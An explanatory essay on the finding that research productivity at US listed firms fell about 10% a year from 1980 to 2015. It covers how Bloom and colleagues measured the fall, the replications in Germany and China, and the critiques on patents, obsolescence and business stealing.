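# Declining research productivity at US listed firms

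## What is research productivity, and why measure it inside firms?

Between 1980 and 2015, the growth that US-listed companies got from each unit of research they paid for fell by an average of about 10% a year.

The finding comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), a working paper by four economists at Stanford and MIT. The final version appeared in the *American Economic Review* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). Growth per unit of research fell, but this doesn't mean that firms stopped growing. A firm can keep growing at its old pace while this ratio falls, provided it keeps adding research. The main calculation leaves out any decade in which a firm shrank.

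The ratio comes from a simple piece of accounting:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is growth divided by the number of researchers, or (Ȧ/A)/S. A is the level of whatever the research improves, such as the yield of a corn field or the sales of a firm. Ȧ is how much A rises in a year, so Ȧ/A is its growth rate, and S is the number of researchers working to improve A. If 200 researchers raise a crop's yield by 2% a year, research productivity is 0.01 percentage points per researcher. If the same growth later takes 400 researchers, research productivity has halved.

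So wherever growth is steady, research productivity falls exactly as fast as the number of researchers rises. Computer chips are the best-known case in the paper. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a growth rate of roughly 35% a year, while research effort rose 18-fold. Bloom and colleagues therefore conclude that research productivity in chips fell by a factor of 18.

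### Why an idea counts as a percentage

Ideas have no natural unit, so Bloom and colleagues follow a convention from growth theory and treat an idea as a proportional improvement. The average new idea raises incomes or yields by a certain percentage, not by a certain number of dollars or bushels. A steady flow of ideas then means steady exponential growth. They note that patent statistics for most of the twentieth century fit this view, but admit that it is "just a convenient definition". They say that a more accurate title for the paper would, in some ways, have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

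Measured research productivity depends on whether output is counted in dollars of added sales or in percentage growth. Suppose a firm with sales of $100 million has a laboratory that adds $5 million of sales every year. Sales grow by 5% at first, but by the time they reach $200 million, the same laboratory produces growth of only 2.5%. Output per researcher has halved in percentage terms, although it is unchanged in dollars.

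Equitable Growth raised this point in its *Should-Read* notice on the working paper. It agreed that ideas are getting harder to find on the authors' specification, but asked why that specification should be the benchmark. The best answer is that the paper tests theories of exponential growth, and the benchmark comes from those theories. The authors also drop percentages where the thing being improved does not grow exponentially. For medicines, they count the new drugs that US regulators approved, and approvals per unit of research still fell by a factor of five between 1970 and 2014. The use of percentages alone therefore does not explain the pattern. For firms, however, every measure in the paper is a growth rate, so the objection still applies. The firm figures show how much research it takes to sustain a given percentage growth rate. Measuring what a researcher adds in dollars requires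 a different calculation.

### The constant-productivity hypothesis

The assumption under test is that research productivity does not change over time. Economists write it as

Ȧ/A = αS

where α is a constant. A fixed number of researchers can then sustain a fixed percentage growth rate for ever. Paul Romer's model of 1990 and the model that Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published in 1992 both have this form. These models founded the modern theory of growth through ideas, and according to Bloom and colleagues the overwhelming majority of growth papers in the decade before 2017 still relied on the same assumption.

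Part of its appeal is the policy implication that a lasting rise in research raises the growth rate permanently. Suppose 10,000 researchers produce growth of 2% a year, and a government pays for another 10,000. If α is constant, growth rises to 4% and stays there. After 35 years incomes have roughly quadrupled, where they would otherwise have doubled, and the gap keeps widening.

It also implies that if the population grows and a constant share of people work in research, the economy's growth rate must rise exponentially, because the number of researchers grows too. This did not happen in the twentieth century. Charles Jones, later one of the four authors, explains the problem in *Growth* (Jones 1998), a short guide to the models.

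Jones had addressed this problem in 1995 with a model in which research productivity falls as the technology level rises, and Samuel Kortum and Paul Segerstrom later built models with the same property. A parameter, β, determines how fast research productivity falls. In these models, doubling the research workforce speeds up growth for a while and leaves people permanently richer than they would have been. But growth then gradually returns to a long-run rate that depends on how fast the population, and with it the supply of researchers, is growing. If the population stops growing, exponential growth in income per person eventually stops as well. Whether research productivity is constant therefore determines whether a research subsidy permanently raises the growth rate or produces a one-off gain in the level of income.

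### Turning budgets into researchers

Company accounts seldom give a usable count of researchers, but they do give spending on research and development, which includes salaries, equipment and materials. Bloom and colleagues divide that spending by the average wage of college graduates to get the number of effective researchers, meaning the number of graduates the firm could have hired with the money.

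Dividing research spending by a price index, the usual way to correct for inflation, would overstate the growth of research input. In a growing economy wages rise faster than prices, because workers produce more. A laboratory that employs the same 100 people for thirty years will therefore need a budget that grows well ahead of inflation. Correcting only for prices would count this as growing research input. If the firm's growth rate held steady, its research productivity would appear to fall even if the constant-productivity hypothesis were true.

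The algebra is short. Suppose that research uses goods as well as people, so that the yearly improvement depends on real spending R:

Ȧ = αR

Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of αR/A. In an economy on a steady growth path R rises in step with A, so growth is constant, but growth divided by R falls as A rises. Now bring in the wage, w:

Ȧ/A = (αw/A) × (R/w)

The wage also rises in step with A, so both terms in brackets are constant if the hypothesis holds. The first term is research productivity and the second is the number of effective researchers. A downward trend in research productivity is therefore evidence against the hypothesis.

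In an invented example, a firm spends $10 million a year on research when the average graduate earns $100,000, which gives it 100 effective researchers. Its sales grow by 5% a year after inflation. Some years later, its research budget has tripled to $30 million and graduate wages have doubled to $200,000, so it has 150 effective researchers, but sales are still growing by 5%. Its research productivity has fallen by a third, from 0.05 percentage points of growth per effective researcher to 0.033. If productivity had stayed constant, 150 effective researchers would have produced growth of 7.5%.

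Suppose instead that the budget had only doubled, in line with wages. The firm would still have 100 effective researchers, and its research productivity would not have changed. But if prices had risen by half over the same years, adjusting the budget with a price index would make research spending appear to rise by a third and productivity appear to fall by a quarter.

Using the wage also partly accounts for a shortage of talent. If a firm hires the best researchers first and less able ones later, the later ones earn less and so add less to the total.

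One weak point is the wage series, which is the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, and their average income would then rise more slowly than the pay of a graduate of constant ability. Research effort would seem to grow faster than it really did, and research productivity would seem to fall faster. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they repeated all their calculations with GDP per person in place of the graduate wage.

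The ratio also assumes that twice as many researchers working at the same time will find twice as many ideas. If they duplicate each other's work, they will find fewer, and this will account for some of the measured decline. The authors reply that even if they made an extreme allowance for duplication by halving the growth of research effort, the decline would be smaller but would remain.

### Why economy-wide data could not settle the matter

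For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measure output by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. They measure input as national investment in research and other intellectual property, again divided by a wage. From the 1930s to the 2000s, research effort rose by a factor of 23 and research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Nearly all of the fall comes from the rise in research effort, because slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

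This restates Jones's 1995 argument. By the end of the 1990s, Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson, Pietro Peretto, Alwyn Young and Peter Howitt had all answered it by pointing out that a larger economy makes more kinds of product, each of which needs its own research.

Suppose 1,000 researchers work on ten products, 100 on each, and every product improves by 2% a year. A generation later, there are 10,000 researchers and 100 products, but each product still has 100 researchers and improves by 2% a year. Research productivity is constant for each product. An economist with only the national totals would see ten times as many researchers and the same 2% growth, and would report that research productivity had fallen by 90%.

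Young (1998), in *Growth without Scale Effects*, took the idea from Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who studied the history of invention in the 1930s. Gilfillan had noticed that inventors tend to meet one need in many ways at once. He found 18 radically different methods of contraception in a single book. A bigger market makes room for more such methods, and people are better off for the choice, but improving all 18 takes more research than improving one. Total research can then rise with no gain in the speed at which any method gets better. (In Young's own model a proportional subsidy to innovation only adds to the variety of products and leaves long-run growth where it was, so constant productivity inside each product does not guarantee that subsidies raise growth.)

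Jones objected that this solution works only if the number of products grows exactly in proportion to the population. If the number of products grows more slowly, research per product rises and the model again predicts ever-faster growth. If it grows faster, research per product falls and improvement within each product eventually fades to nothing.

There was also evidence on the other side. *Scale effects in endogenous growth theory* used US data for 1964 to 2001 to show that the total number of research workers rose while the number per establishment (individual workplace) had no long-run trend. Ha and Howitt (2007), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, found that the growth rate of research input had fallen to about a third of its early-1950s level without a matching slowdown in productivity growth. That is hard to reconcile with a theory in which growth depends on adding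 researchers ever faster. As late as 2019, a survey of the field, *The decades-long dispute over scale effects in the Theory of Economic Growth*, judged that the empirical evidence favoured models in which growth can continue without a growing research workforce.

But national totals and averages per workplace cannot show what happened to any one product. A direct test of the hypothesis has to compare a product's growth with the research that went into it.

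### Why firms

Bloom and colleagues began with case studies of chips, crops and medicines, where they could measure both sides of the ratio fairly well. But these fields might have been unusual. The product-variety argument might also apply to firms within a field, because some growth models treat each firm as making a separate product. If the number of firms breeding corn or designing chips is rising quickly, research per firm and research productivity inside each firm could both be flat, even while research productivity for corn or chips as a whole falls.

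Firm accounts provide evidence on both doubts. The authors used Compustat, a commercial database of listed companies' published accounts, and started from 15,128 firms that had reported some research spending since 1980. These firms work in many industries, and their accounts allow each firm's research to be compared with its own growth. If the product-variety argument held within firms, the number of effective researchers per firm should have stayed roughly constant. Among firms that the authors could follow from one decade to the next, it rose by an average of 2.4% to 8.8% a year, depending on the sample.

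A firm is still an imperfect stand-in for a product. Several firms may be improving the same product, and a single firm may spread its researchers over more products, so its total research could rise while its research per product stays flat. Listed firms that report research spending are also larger than most firms and disproportionately in manufacturing. Their accounts contain no direct record of ideas, only sales, staff and market value, which can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to research. The authors accept that the firm data are less precise than their case studies and use the data to complement those studies.

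## How was it measured at listed firms, and how fast did it fall?

Bloom and colleagues compare each firm with itself a decade or more later. For each decade, they average the firm's yearly growth rates and divide the result by its effective number of researchers. They then calculate how fast this ratio changed between the firm's first and last decades, and average that rate across firms.

Take an invented firm. In the 1990s its sales grow by 8% a year and it has 200 effective researchers, so its research productivity is 0.04 percentage points of growth per researcher. In the 2000s its sales grow by 5% a year and it has 300, which gives about 0.017. The ratio has fallen by a factor of 2.4. The midpoints of the two decades are ten years apart, so the fall is 8.8% a year. (The rates compound continuously: a halving over ten years counts as 6.9% a year.)

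The average weights each firm by its number of effective researchers, so a firm with 10,000 counts a hundred times as much as one with 100.

### Four signs of new ideas

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses growth in sales, market value, employment and sales per worker as signs of new ideas. It adjusts sales and market value for inflation. Market value is included because a firm's share price tends to jump on news that it has won a patent. Firms with more patents also tend to increase their staff and sales afterwards.

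In the standard models of firm size, sales per worker does not show how productive a firm is, although it seems like the most natural measure. A firm that finds a better way to make something either hires more people until an extra worker brings in no more there than at any other firm, or cuts its price and sells more. Either way, the firm grows and its sales per worker returns to the same level as other firms'. The paper also reports sales per worker because it does track productivity in models where every firm needs some fixed overhead staff.

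A merger, or customers won from a rival, can also raise these measures.

### Which firms remain

The starting point is the full set of 15,128 Compustat firms. The decades are the 1980s, the 1990s, 2000–2007 and 2010–2015. The authors drop 2008 and 2009 because of the financial crisis. A firm also has to pass three tests:

- It has at least three yearly growth figures in a decade.
- Its average growth in that decade is positive. The authors argue that innovation does not make a firm shrink, and a negative research productivity would make no sense in their framework.
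- It has data on both growth and research for two consecutive decades.

These rules remove most of the firms. On the sales measure, 1,712 firms can be followed over two decades (about 11% of the original number), 469 over three, and 149 (1%) over four. The remaining firms all stayed listed, kept reporting research and kept growing. Listed firms have also become less typical of American invention, with their share of US patents falling from 63% in the 1970s to 55% in the 2010s, according to *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026).

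### The size of the fall

Research productivity fell on every measure and over every length of time. The table gives the average change per year, with the number of firms in brackets.

| Idea output | Two decades | Three decades | Four decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | −13.6% (1,712) | −11.1% (469) | −12.3% (149) |
| Market value | −12.2% (1,124) | −9.2% (335) | −8.8% (125) |
| Employment | −10.3% (1,395) | −14.5% (319) | −11.5% (101) |
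| Sales per worker | −7.9% (1,444) | −4.5% (337) | −4.2% (109) |

Research productivity fell by 4% to 8% a year if sales per worker is taken as the best guide to a firm's productivity, regardless of what the models imply. The other three measures give falls of 9% to 15% a year.

Bloom and colleagues write in their introduction that research productivity at these firms fell by around 10% a year, but in their discussion of the firm data they put the fall at about 9%. They do not explain the difference. The 10% may be the average of all twelve figures in the table, which is 10.0%, and the 9% may be the average of the four figures for firms followed over four decades, which is 9.2%. A January 2017 draft, written before they added sales per worker, is consistent with this explanation. In it they gave the average as about 11%, and the four-decade figures average 10.9%.

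If research productivity falls 9% a year, it falls by a factor of about 15 over thirty years. A firm would need 15 times as many researchers as at the start to grow at the same percentage rate. At 10% a year, the factor is 20.

Research productivity trends varied widely across firms. Among firms followed for two decades on the sales measure, 22.1% had rising research productivity and only 3.0% had roughly constant productivity, meaning that it changed by less than 1% a year. The share with rising productivity was 11.9% among firms followed for three decades and 14.8% among those followed for four. The paper's claim that productivity fell at more than 85% of firms in the sample is therefore true of firms followed for three or four decades, but not of the two-decade group, where it fell at about 78%.

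The authors treat the tiny share of firms with constant research productivity as evidence against the constant-productivity hypothesis. This is weak evidence on its own, because sales growth is so erratic that few firms would have measured productivity growth within 1% of zero even if their true productivity had never changed. The better evidence is that measured productivity fell at more than three times as many firms as it rose.

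### Do the sample rules produce the fall?

The rule against negative growth could bias the result in either direction. It makes the fall look smaller by removing firms whose research stopped paying off, and larger by removing firms that began with a bad decade and then recovered.

Bloom and colleagues also added back the shrinking firms they had excluded, counting any growth rate below 1% as 1%. This raised the three-decade sales sample from 469 firms to 986, and research productivity still fell by 10.3% a year. When they also trimmed an equal number of firms at the top of the growth range, it fell by 8.9% a year. The 1% floor is arbitrary, however. If a firm goes from 8% growth to a loss of sales, its measured growth drops eightfold with this floor, but would drop eightyfold with a floor of 0.1%.

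The same problem affects the main result, because a firm whose growth falls from 5% to 0.1% is counted as a fiftyfold decline. A few large firms like this could make the average decline look much steeper.

Other variations raise or lower the estimated fall. It is 9.2% using each firm's median growth instead of its mean, 12.3% among firms whose research increased throughout, and 14.4% after excluding every firm with a decade of negative growth.

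The row for unweighted averages, which should count small and large firms equally, matches the benchmark in every figure: 469 firms, research up by a factor of 3.8, and productivity down by a factor of 9.2. The two rows already matched in the January 2017 draft. Weighted and unweighted averages of such different firms are unlikely to agree that closely, so *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* probably reports the same calculation twice. It is therefore unclear whether productivity fell as much at the typical listed firm as at the large ones. The replication archive, *Data and Code for: Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, includes a Compustat folder where other researchers could look for the answer.

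The wage used to convert research budgets into numbers of researchers has little effect on the results. In the main results, research productivity measured by sales falls 11.1% a year over three decades. In the *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019), the fall is 10.1% if the wage grows an extra 1% a year, and 10.3% if GDP per person replaces the wage. For productivity measured by sales per worker, the fall is 4.5% in the main results and 3.4% and 3.8% with these changes. An error in wage growth changes the estimated fall by almost the same amount, so only an enormous error could eliminate the fall in the sales measure. A moderate allowance for researchers who duplicate each other's work (a λ of 0.75) has a similar effect, reducing the falls to 9.4% for sales and 3.9% for sales per worker.

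### The Census check

For the published version, Bloom and colleagues repeated the measurement with confidential data from the US Census Bureau. They matched the manufacturing censuses of 1982, 1992, 2002 and 2012 with the government's surveys of business research, which gave them about 1,300 firms. Research productivity at these firms fell by about 8% a year.

This sample fills several gaps in Compustat. Bloom and colleagues point out that it includes private companies and the American subsidiaries of foreign ones, that firms must answer by law, and that the Census Bureau checks large firms' answers against their tax records. Companies also have less reason to exaggerate their research here than when they report to investors. But the data leave out American firms' foreign sales and research, which are often substantial for large manufacturers.

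The surveys also record how many scientists and engineers a firm employs. This headcount measures research effort directly, so spending doesn't have to be converted into a number of researchers.

The sample includes private firms, but it is less broad than that suggests. According to *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025), the research survey covered mainly large manufacturers until 1992, when it added small firms and several other industries. Any firm with a record from the 1980s is therefore likely to be large.

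### More research or slower growth?

Research productivity can fall because a firm adds researchers or because its growth slows. For the US economy as a whole, nearly all of the fall came from added research, but the results for firms are different. Because the rates are continuously compounded, the part of the fall due to slower growth is the total rate of decline minus the growth rate of research. Bloom and colleagues do not report this split, but it can be calculated from their figures.

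| Measure and sample | Total fall per year | From more research | From slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, two decades | 13.6% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Sales, three decades | 11.1% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| Sales, three decades, shrinking firms kept | 8.9% to 10.3% | 4.1% | 4.8% to 6.2% |
| Sales, four decades | 12.3% | 8.7% | 3.6% |
| Market value, three decades | 9.2% | 5.6% | 3.6% |
| Employment, three decades | 14.5% | 6.9% | 7.6% |
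| Sales per worker, three decades | 4.5% | 2.4% | 2.1% |

In the sample that tracks sales over two decades, research roughly doubled while sales growth roughly halved. When shrinking firms are added back to the sample, slower growth accounts for more than half of the fall in research productivity.

Some of the slowdown may come from the Great Recession. The years 2008 and 2009 could be left out of the Compustat data, but not the Census data, where the last two data points are 2002 and 2012.

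A firm's growth can also slow as it ages, even without a recession. Companies often list their shares when they are young and doing well, and few keep growing that fast. Every firm in the calculation is older in its last decade than in its first. If a firm joined the sample during an unusually good decade, its growth would probably have slowed afterwards however productive its research was, an effect called regression to the mean. This slowdown would appear in the calculation as a fall in research productivity. Comparing firms of the same age in different decades would better separate this effect from a real decline in research productivity.

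Even if ageing and recessions explained all of the slowdown, the column for added research would remain, at 6.7% a year for sales over three decades and 2.4% for sales per worker. That part is harder to dismiss because, if research productivity had been constant, a 3.8-fold rise in research should have lifted a firm's sales growth from, say, 5% a year to 19%, and no such increase occurred.

The measurement of this part of the fall also has weaknesses. Firms that do well can afford to hire more researchers, so a sample of survivors will tend to show research rising quickly. Including the shrinking firms that had been left out cuts the yearly growth of research from 6.7% to 4.1%. Mergers can also make research productivity appear to fall. If two firms with 100 researchers each are both growing by 5% a year and one buys the other, the merged firm has 200 researchers and still grows by 5%. Its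 measured research productivity is half that of either original firm, although nothing has changed in their laboratories.

For these reasons, it is more certain that research productivity fell than how fast it fell. Reasonable choices of measure and sample give declines of about 4% to 14% a year, and some of that is the ordinary slowing of firms as they age.

### Germany and China

Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, asked whether the American result was regression to the mean. The United States had grown exceptionally fast after the Second World War, so a later decline might have been specific to the country. They applied the same sample rules to firms in Germany and China, but their data allowed comparisons only between consecutive decades.

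The German data come from a voluntary yearly innovation survey for 1992 to 2017, which covers many small private firms and has a median firm size of 31 employees. The Chinese data cover companies listed on the mainland stock exchanges from 2001 to 2019. Most of the German firms have no market value to measure, so sales of new products are used instead.

| Idea output | Germany: research | Germany: research productivity | China: research | China: research productivity |
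|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | +3.8% | −7.8% | +21.4% | −27.3% |
| Employment | +2.8% | −7.0% | +24.0% | −15.4% |
| Sales per worker | +1.5% | −2.4% | +21.0% | −23.1% |
| Sales of new products | +4.9% | −3.7% | – | – |
| Market value | – | – | +21.2% | −29.3% |

The German falls average 5.2% a year, and on the sales measure about half of the fall comes from slower growth, much as in the two-decade American sample. Sales of new products are the most direct sign of innovation in either country's data. On that measure, research rose faster than productivity fell, so growth in new-product sales must have picked up slightly. Productivity fell because research increased proportionally more than growth did, not because growth slowed, though this result rests on only 230 firms.

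Boeing and Hünermund also found that the fall in Germany came mainly from larger firms with big research budgets. This makes the lack of an unweighted result for American listed firms more important, because a few very large firms may also strongly affect the average there.

Research productivity at Chinese firms fell by an average of 23.8% a year, fast enough to halve it every three years. Boeing and Hünermund warn against projecting this rate forward. Between 2010–2014 and 2015–2019, the fall was only 7.3% a year. They link the faster fall earlier on to China's shift from growth through capital investment to growth through innovation. A firm that expands mainly by building factories and has hardly any researchers starts with a very high ratio of growth to research, which has little to do with ideas.

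The replication makes it unlikely that the fall was specific to the United States. It cannot show how much of the fall comes from firms aging, because it follows each firm over time under the same rules.

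## Does the fall show that ideas are getting harder to find?

Research raises growth in two steps. It produces ideas, and the ideas make firms grow. The ratio of growth to research falls if either step gets harder, and we cannot tell from the ratio alone which one did. Bloom and colleagues attribute the fall to the first step. Their critics mostly accept the figures, but some look for the cause in the second step, and others argue that the ratio would have fallen even if researchers had remained equally productive.

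### Growth without new ideas

Sales and employment change for many reasons besides new technology. Matt Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence*, written for the OECD, gives the example of a firm that enters a larger market and earns more from the same technology. Luck of this kind makes the figures noisier, but it would create a downward trend only if firms had become steadily less lucky.

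Business stealing could lower measured research productivity even if ideas are not getting harder to find. Suppose two firms share a market that grows by 3% a year, and each doubles its research to win customers from the other. If their efforts cancel out, both firms still grow by 3%, so the measured research productivity of each halves, even though their laboratories may be finding twice as many ideas as before.

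In reply, Bloom and colleagues cite *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, a 2013 study of Compustat firms by Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen. It distinguishes firms that work on similar technologies from firms that sell similar products. When one firm does research, others working on similar technologies tend to benefit because they can use some of the resulting knowledge, while its competitors tend to lose customers. The knowledge effect was larger, and society's return on research was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for it.

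This is a good reason to think that firms' research does more than move customers from one firm to another. It is weaker support for the trend, because the study measured an average balance in data that end in 2001. If business stealing has grown since the 1980s, that would explain part of the fall in research productivity.

Bloom and colleagues themselves suggest a related explanation, that established firms may do more defensive research. A market leader might develop and patent variants of its product that it never means to sell, so that nobody else can sell them. If such work takes up a growing share of research budgets, growth per researcher falls, however good the other researchers are at finding ideas.

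### Knowledge that wears out

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object to dividing this decade's growth by this decade's research. They are agricultural economists, and in their field research can take decades to reach farmers and eventually stops being useful. Most studies of research and productivity therefore use a stock of knowledge:

this year's stock = (1 − d) × last year's stock + new research

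Here d is the obsolescence rate, the share of the stock that goes out of date each year. Productivity depends on the size of the stock.

In this model, a constant amount of research eventually produces no growth. If d is 15% and a firm adds 15 units of research every year, its stock levels off at 100, where each year's research only replaces what has gone out of date. If research grows by 5% a year, the stock eventually grows by 5% a year too, and productivity rises at a steady rate. Productivity growth divided by research then keeps falling by about 5% a year, even though each unit of research adds as much to the stock as before.

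The constant-productivity hypothesis is false in this model too, since a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain growth. Alston and Pardey dispute only the conclusion that researchers have become less productive. They write that they would have objected much less to a paper that asked whether exponential growth was getting harder to achieve.

Alston and Pardey's point about delays matters less for firms than for farming. The two leading models of agricultural research spread its effects over 35 and 50 years. For industrial research, they cite a review of 1,464 estimates, of which 88% allowed no delay before research had an effect and 64% assumed an obsolescence rate of 15% a year. At that rate, four-fifths of a year's research is out of date within ten years. Assuming no delay is unrealistic, but allowing for one would barely change the trend in the firm figures. If research grows at a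 steady rate, using this year's research instead of that of six years ago makes the divisor too large by the same proportion in every decade, so the rate of decline stays the same.

Obsolescence is harder to dismiss. It could explain the part of the fall in research productivity that comes from added research, but it would explain the slowdown in sales growth only if research began to grow more slowly or knowledge began to go out of date faster.

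Wheat breeding shows how growth can slow while the number of new ideas rises. American farmers adopted 20 to 30 new varieties a year between 1985 and 2004, and about 70 a year by the mid-2010s. The number of scientists breeding wheat stayed at around 200. Alston and Pardey conclude that breeders have become more productive in recent decades, although wheat yields have risen by a constant amount each year and so by a shrinking percentage. The extra varieties have not brought faster percentage growth partly because breeders have to replace varieties as pests and diseases adapt to them. The average age of the varieties in American fields fell from 36 years in 1919 to 9 years in 2019. However, a count of varieties gives minor and major improvements the same weight, so it is weak evidence that the ideas are as good as before.

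### Patents per research dollar

Fort and colleagues measured each step separately, using patents to represent ideas. They matched US patents to Census Bureau records of all private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021.

For firms in the government's research surveys, patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. For Compustat firms, the group behind the 10% figure, the ratio ended below where it started, but two measures that allow for quality rose. One was citations by other firms, and the other was "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Fort and colleagues adjusted research spending for consumer prices. This choice does not favor the critics' case, because adjusting for wages, which usually rise faster, would have made patents per unit of research rise more.

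In the late 1970s, a 1% increase in a firm's research spending was associated with an estimated 0.26% increase in its patents. By the 2010s, the estimate had risen to 0.48%.

This rising response is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is estimated from differences between firms in how their research and patents changed within the same period. If ideas became harder to find for every firm at once, the effect would appear in the average number of patents for the period, after allowing for research. Fort and colleagues estimated that average separately. It fell significantly in only two of their 18 versions of the estimate, and they see no systematic decline. But one of those two is the most straightforward version, which compares patents granted with research spending.

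The 2020 paper argues that patents are a poor measure of invention because the meaning of a patent has changed over time. If patents became easier to obtain, or firms began to patent smaller advances, patents per research dollar could rise while invention stagnated. Fort and colleagues reply that the rise also appears in citations and breakthroughs. They add that if patents had become less valuable, the link between patents and growth should have weakened, and it did not.

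More basically, the two papers define research productivity differently. Fort and colleagues measure new ideas per unit of research, while Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth per unit of research. Even a constant flow of patents is a shrinking percentage of a growing stock. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates predict more patents from more research, but not necessarily faster growth in the stock. They find that the national patent stock has grown at an increasing rate. But real research spending in their data almost tripled, so the stock's growth rate would also have had to almost triple for productivity to stay constant under Bloom and colleagues' definition.

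### From patents to growth

Fort and colleagues compared the growth of each firm's patent stock with its growth in sales per worker. Between 1977 and 1982, firms whose patent stock grew by 10 percentage points more than other firms' had 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker. Between 2012 and 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. The growth in sales per worker that patents did not explain rose until the early 1990s and then declined.

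A second calculation, for total sales, shows the same split. In each five-year period from 2007 to 2017, patents predicted about 2 percentage points of sales growth. Factors common to all firms, together with firms' size and age, subtracted 3 points in the first period and 1 point in the second. Over the full forty years, patents predicted about a quarter of patenting firms' growth.

The cause of the unexplained part is uncertain. Fort and colleagues suggest it may reflect weaker spillovers, meaning that firms now gain less from one another's ideas. This is a large concession, since in Romer's theory an idea sustains growth because many firms can use it. If each new patent helps its owner as much as ever but helps everyone else less, the economy gets less growth from the same number of ideas. They also accept that ideas outside the patent system might matter more for growth and might be getting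 harder to find.

A 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk attributes the fall to markets, arguing that good firms now find it harder to take market share from weaker ones, perhaps because incumbents are entrenched or regulation keeps newcomers out. That would lower the sales growth a firm gets from an idea, and so its measured research productivity. The essay cites an earlier version of the patent study, which found that the stock market value of the average patent had fallen although breakthroughs per research dollar had risen.

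The stronger link between patents and sales per worker does not necessarily contradict this account, because sales per worker may hardly change when a good idea makes a firm bigger. Fort and colleagues' calculation for total sales holds employment growth constant, so it leaves out sales gained by hiring. Neither calculation shows whether a good idea still makes a firm grow as much as it used to.

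### How returns can rise while the ratio falls

Ando and colleagues argue that managers should have noticed a fall of 8% to 10% a year and cut their research, yet research spending has grown. This argument is not decisive, because a 1% improvement is worth ten times as much to a firm with ten times the sales. A growing firm may therefore sensibly pay for more research to get the same percentage gain.

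Their statistical evidence is stronger. They compared the productivity of manufacturing plants with the research spending of the firms that owned them, using more than 670,000 yearly observations. The table shows how much higher productivity was when research was 10% higher. It also gives the gross return, the extra yearly revenue from one more dollar of research stock before deductions for obsolescence.

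| Period | Productivity gain from 10% more research | Gross return, assuming 15% obsolescence | Estimated obsolescence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1991 | 0.10% | 8.8% | 12.3% |
| 1992–1999 | 0.10% | 5.8% | 8.0% |
| 2000–2007 | 0.13% | 21.6% | 23.9% |
| 2008–2018 | 0.19% | 23.5% | 31.5% |

The productivity gain from research also rose in a panel of Compustat firms, so the choice of companies does not fully explain the contrast with the 2020 paper.

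The two results are compatible because the marginal return measures what one more dollar of research stock earns, while research productivity divides all of a firm's growth by all of its research. Rising obsolescence can move them in opposite directions. For example, a firm might have a research stock worth $100 million, 12% of which goes out of date each year. If it spends $17 million on research, the first $12 million replaces old knowledge and the other $5 million makes the stock grow by 5%. If the share going out of date each year later rises to 32% and the firm doubles its budget to $34 million, $32 million replaces old knowledge and the stock grows by only 2%.

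Suppose a 1% larger stock used to raise productivity by 0.010% and now raises it by 0.019%, as in the table. If sales are the same, an extra dollar of stock earns almost twice as much as before. But growth from the stock has fallen from 0.05% to about 0.04% a year, while the research budget has doubled. If wages are unchanged, growth per effective researcher has fallen by about 60%.

In a July 2025 revision, Ando and colleagues give the same explanation, that higher obsolescence slows the build-up of research capital and shortens the life of innovations.

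They inferred obsolescence indirectly, reasoning that firms invest until the return on research equals its cost, which consists of the price of research, the interest rate and the loss from obsolescence. Interest rates and the after-tax price of research had both fallen, and they found no sign that adjustment costs or employers' power over researchers' pay had risen, which left obsolescence as the remaining explanation. They then estimated the rates in the table from how firms cut their own research when rivals spent more. These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 5.8 percentage points for the first period and 7.5 for the last.

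The return on research may not have risen after obsolescence is deducted. The gross return rose by 10 to 32 percentage points, depending on the rate assumed, while estimated obsolescence rose by 19 points. These figures also measure the return to the firm, which includes sales taken from rivals. If a new phone makes a rival's phone obsolete, for example, its maker gains some of the rival's customers. A rising private return can therefore come from better ideas, more business stealing or both.

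### A broad slowdown

Output per hour in American manufacturing grew by about 3.5% a year from 1987 to 2007 and hardly at all from 2010 to 2022. *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown* (Lashkari and Pearce, 2026) examines which firms slowed down. The slowdown should appear in most firms if ideas were getting harder to find, but mainly in lagging firms if the leaders had pulled away and the rest could no longer catch up.

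One study combined Compustat accounts with official industry statistics. It defined leaders as the largest 10% of firms in each industry by employment, and frontier industries as the four with the fastest productivity growth before 2007, including computers and electronics. Leaders and followers slowed down in both frontier and other industries, while research rose relative to output and employment. When firms were ranked by productivity instead, the most productive firms in the frontier industries kept growing, though more slowly, and followers accounted for 88% of the slowdown in labour productivity. But these top performers had little effect on the total because they were mostly small and different firms ranked at the top in each period.

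A broad slowdown could mean that ideas are getting harder to find, but it could also result from anything else that affects most firms, such as weak demand after the financial crisis. Lashkari and Pearce therefore estimated how strongly research in one four-year period raised productivity in the next. For whole industries, the effect was a third to a half smaller when they used data for 1987–2022 than when they stopped at 2006. They had too few years of data to estimate the later period alone, so they compared the early years with the full sample.

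The result is less clear for individual firms. In one version the effect dropped from 0.103 to 0.066, but after an adjustment for changes common to all firms, it was close to zero in both samples and the gap narrowed. The adjustment removes the general slowdown that is in dispute, so it can hide a real loss of research productivity that affects every firm. Without the adjustment, though, a recession that slows every firm can look like such a loss.

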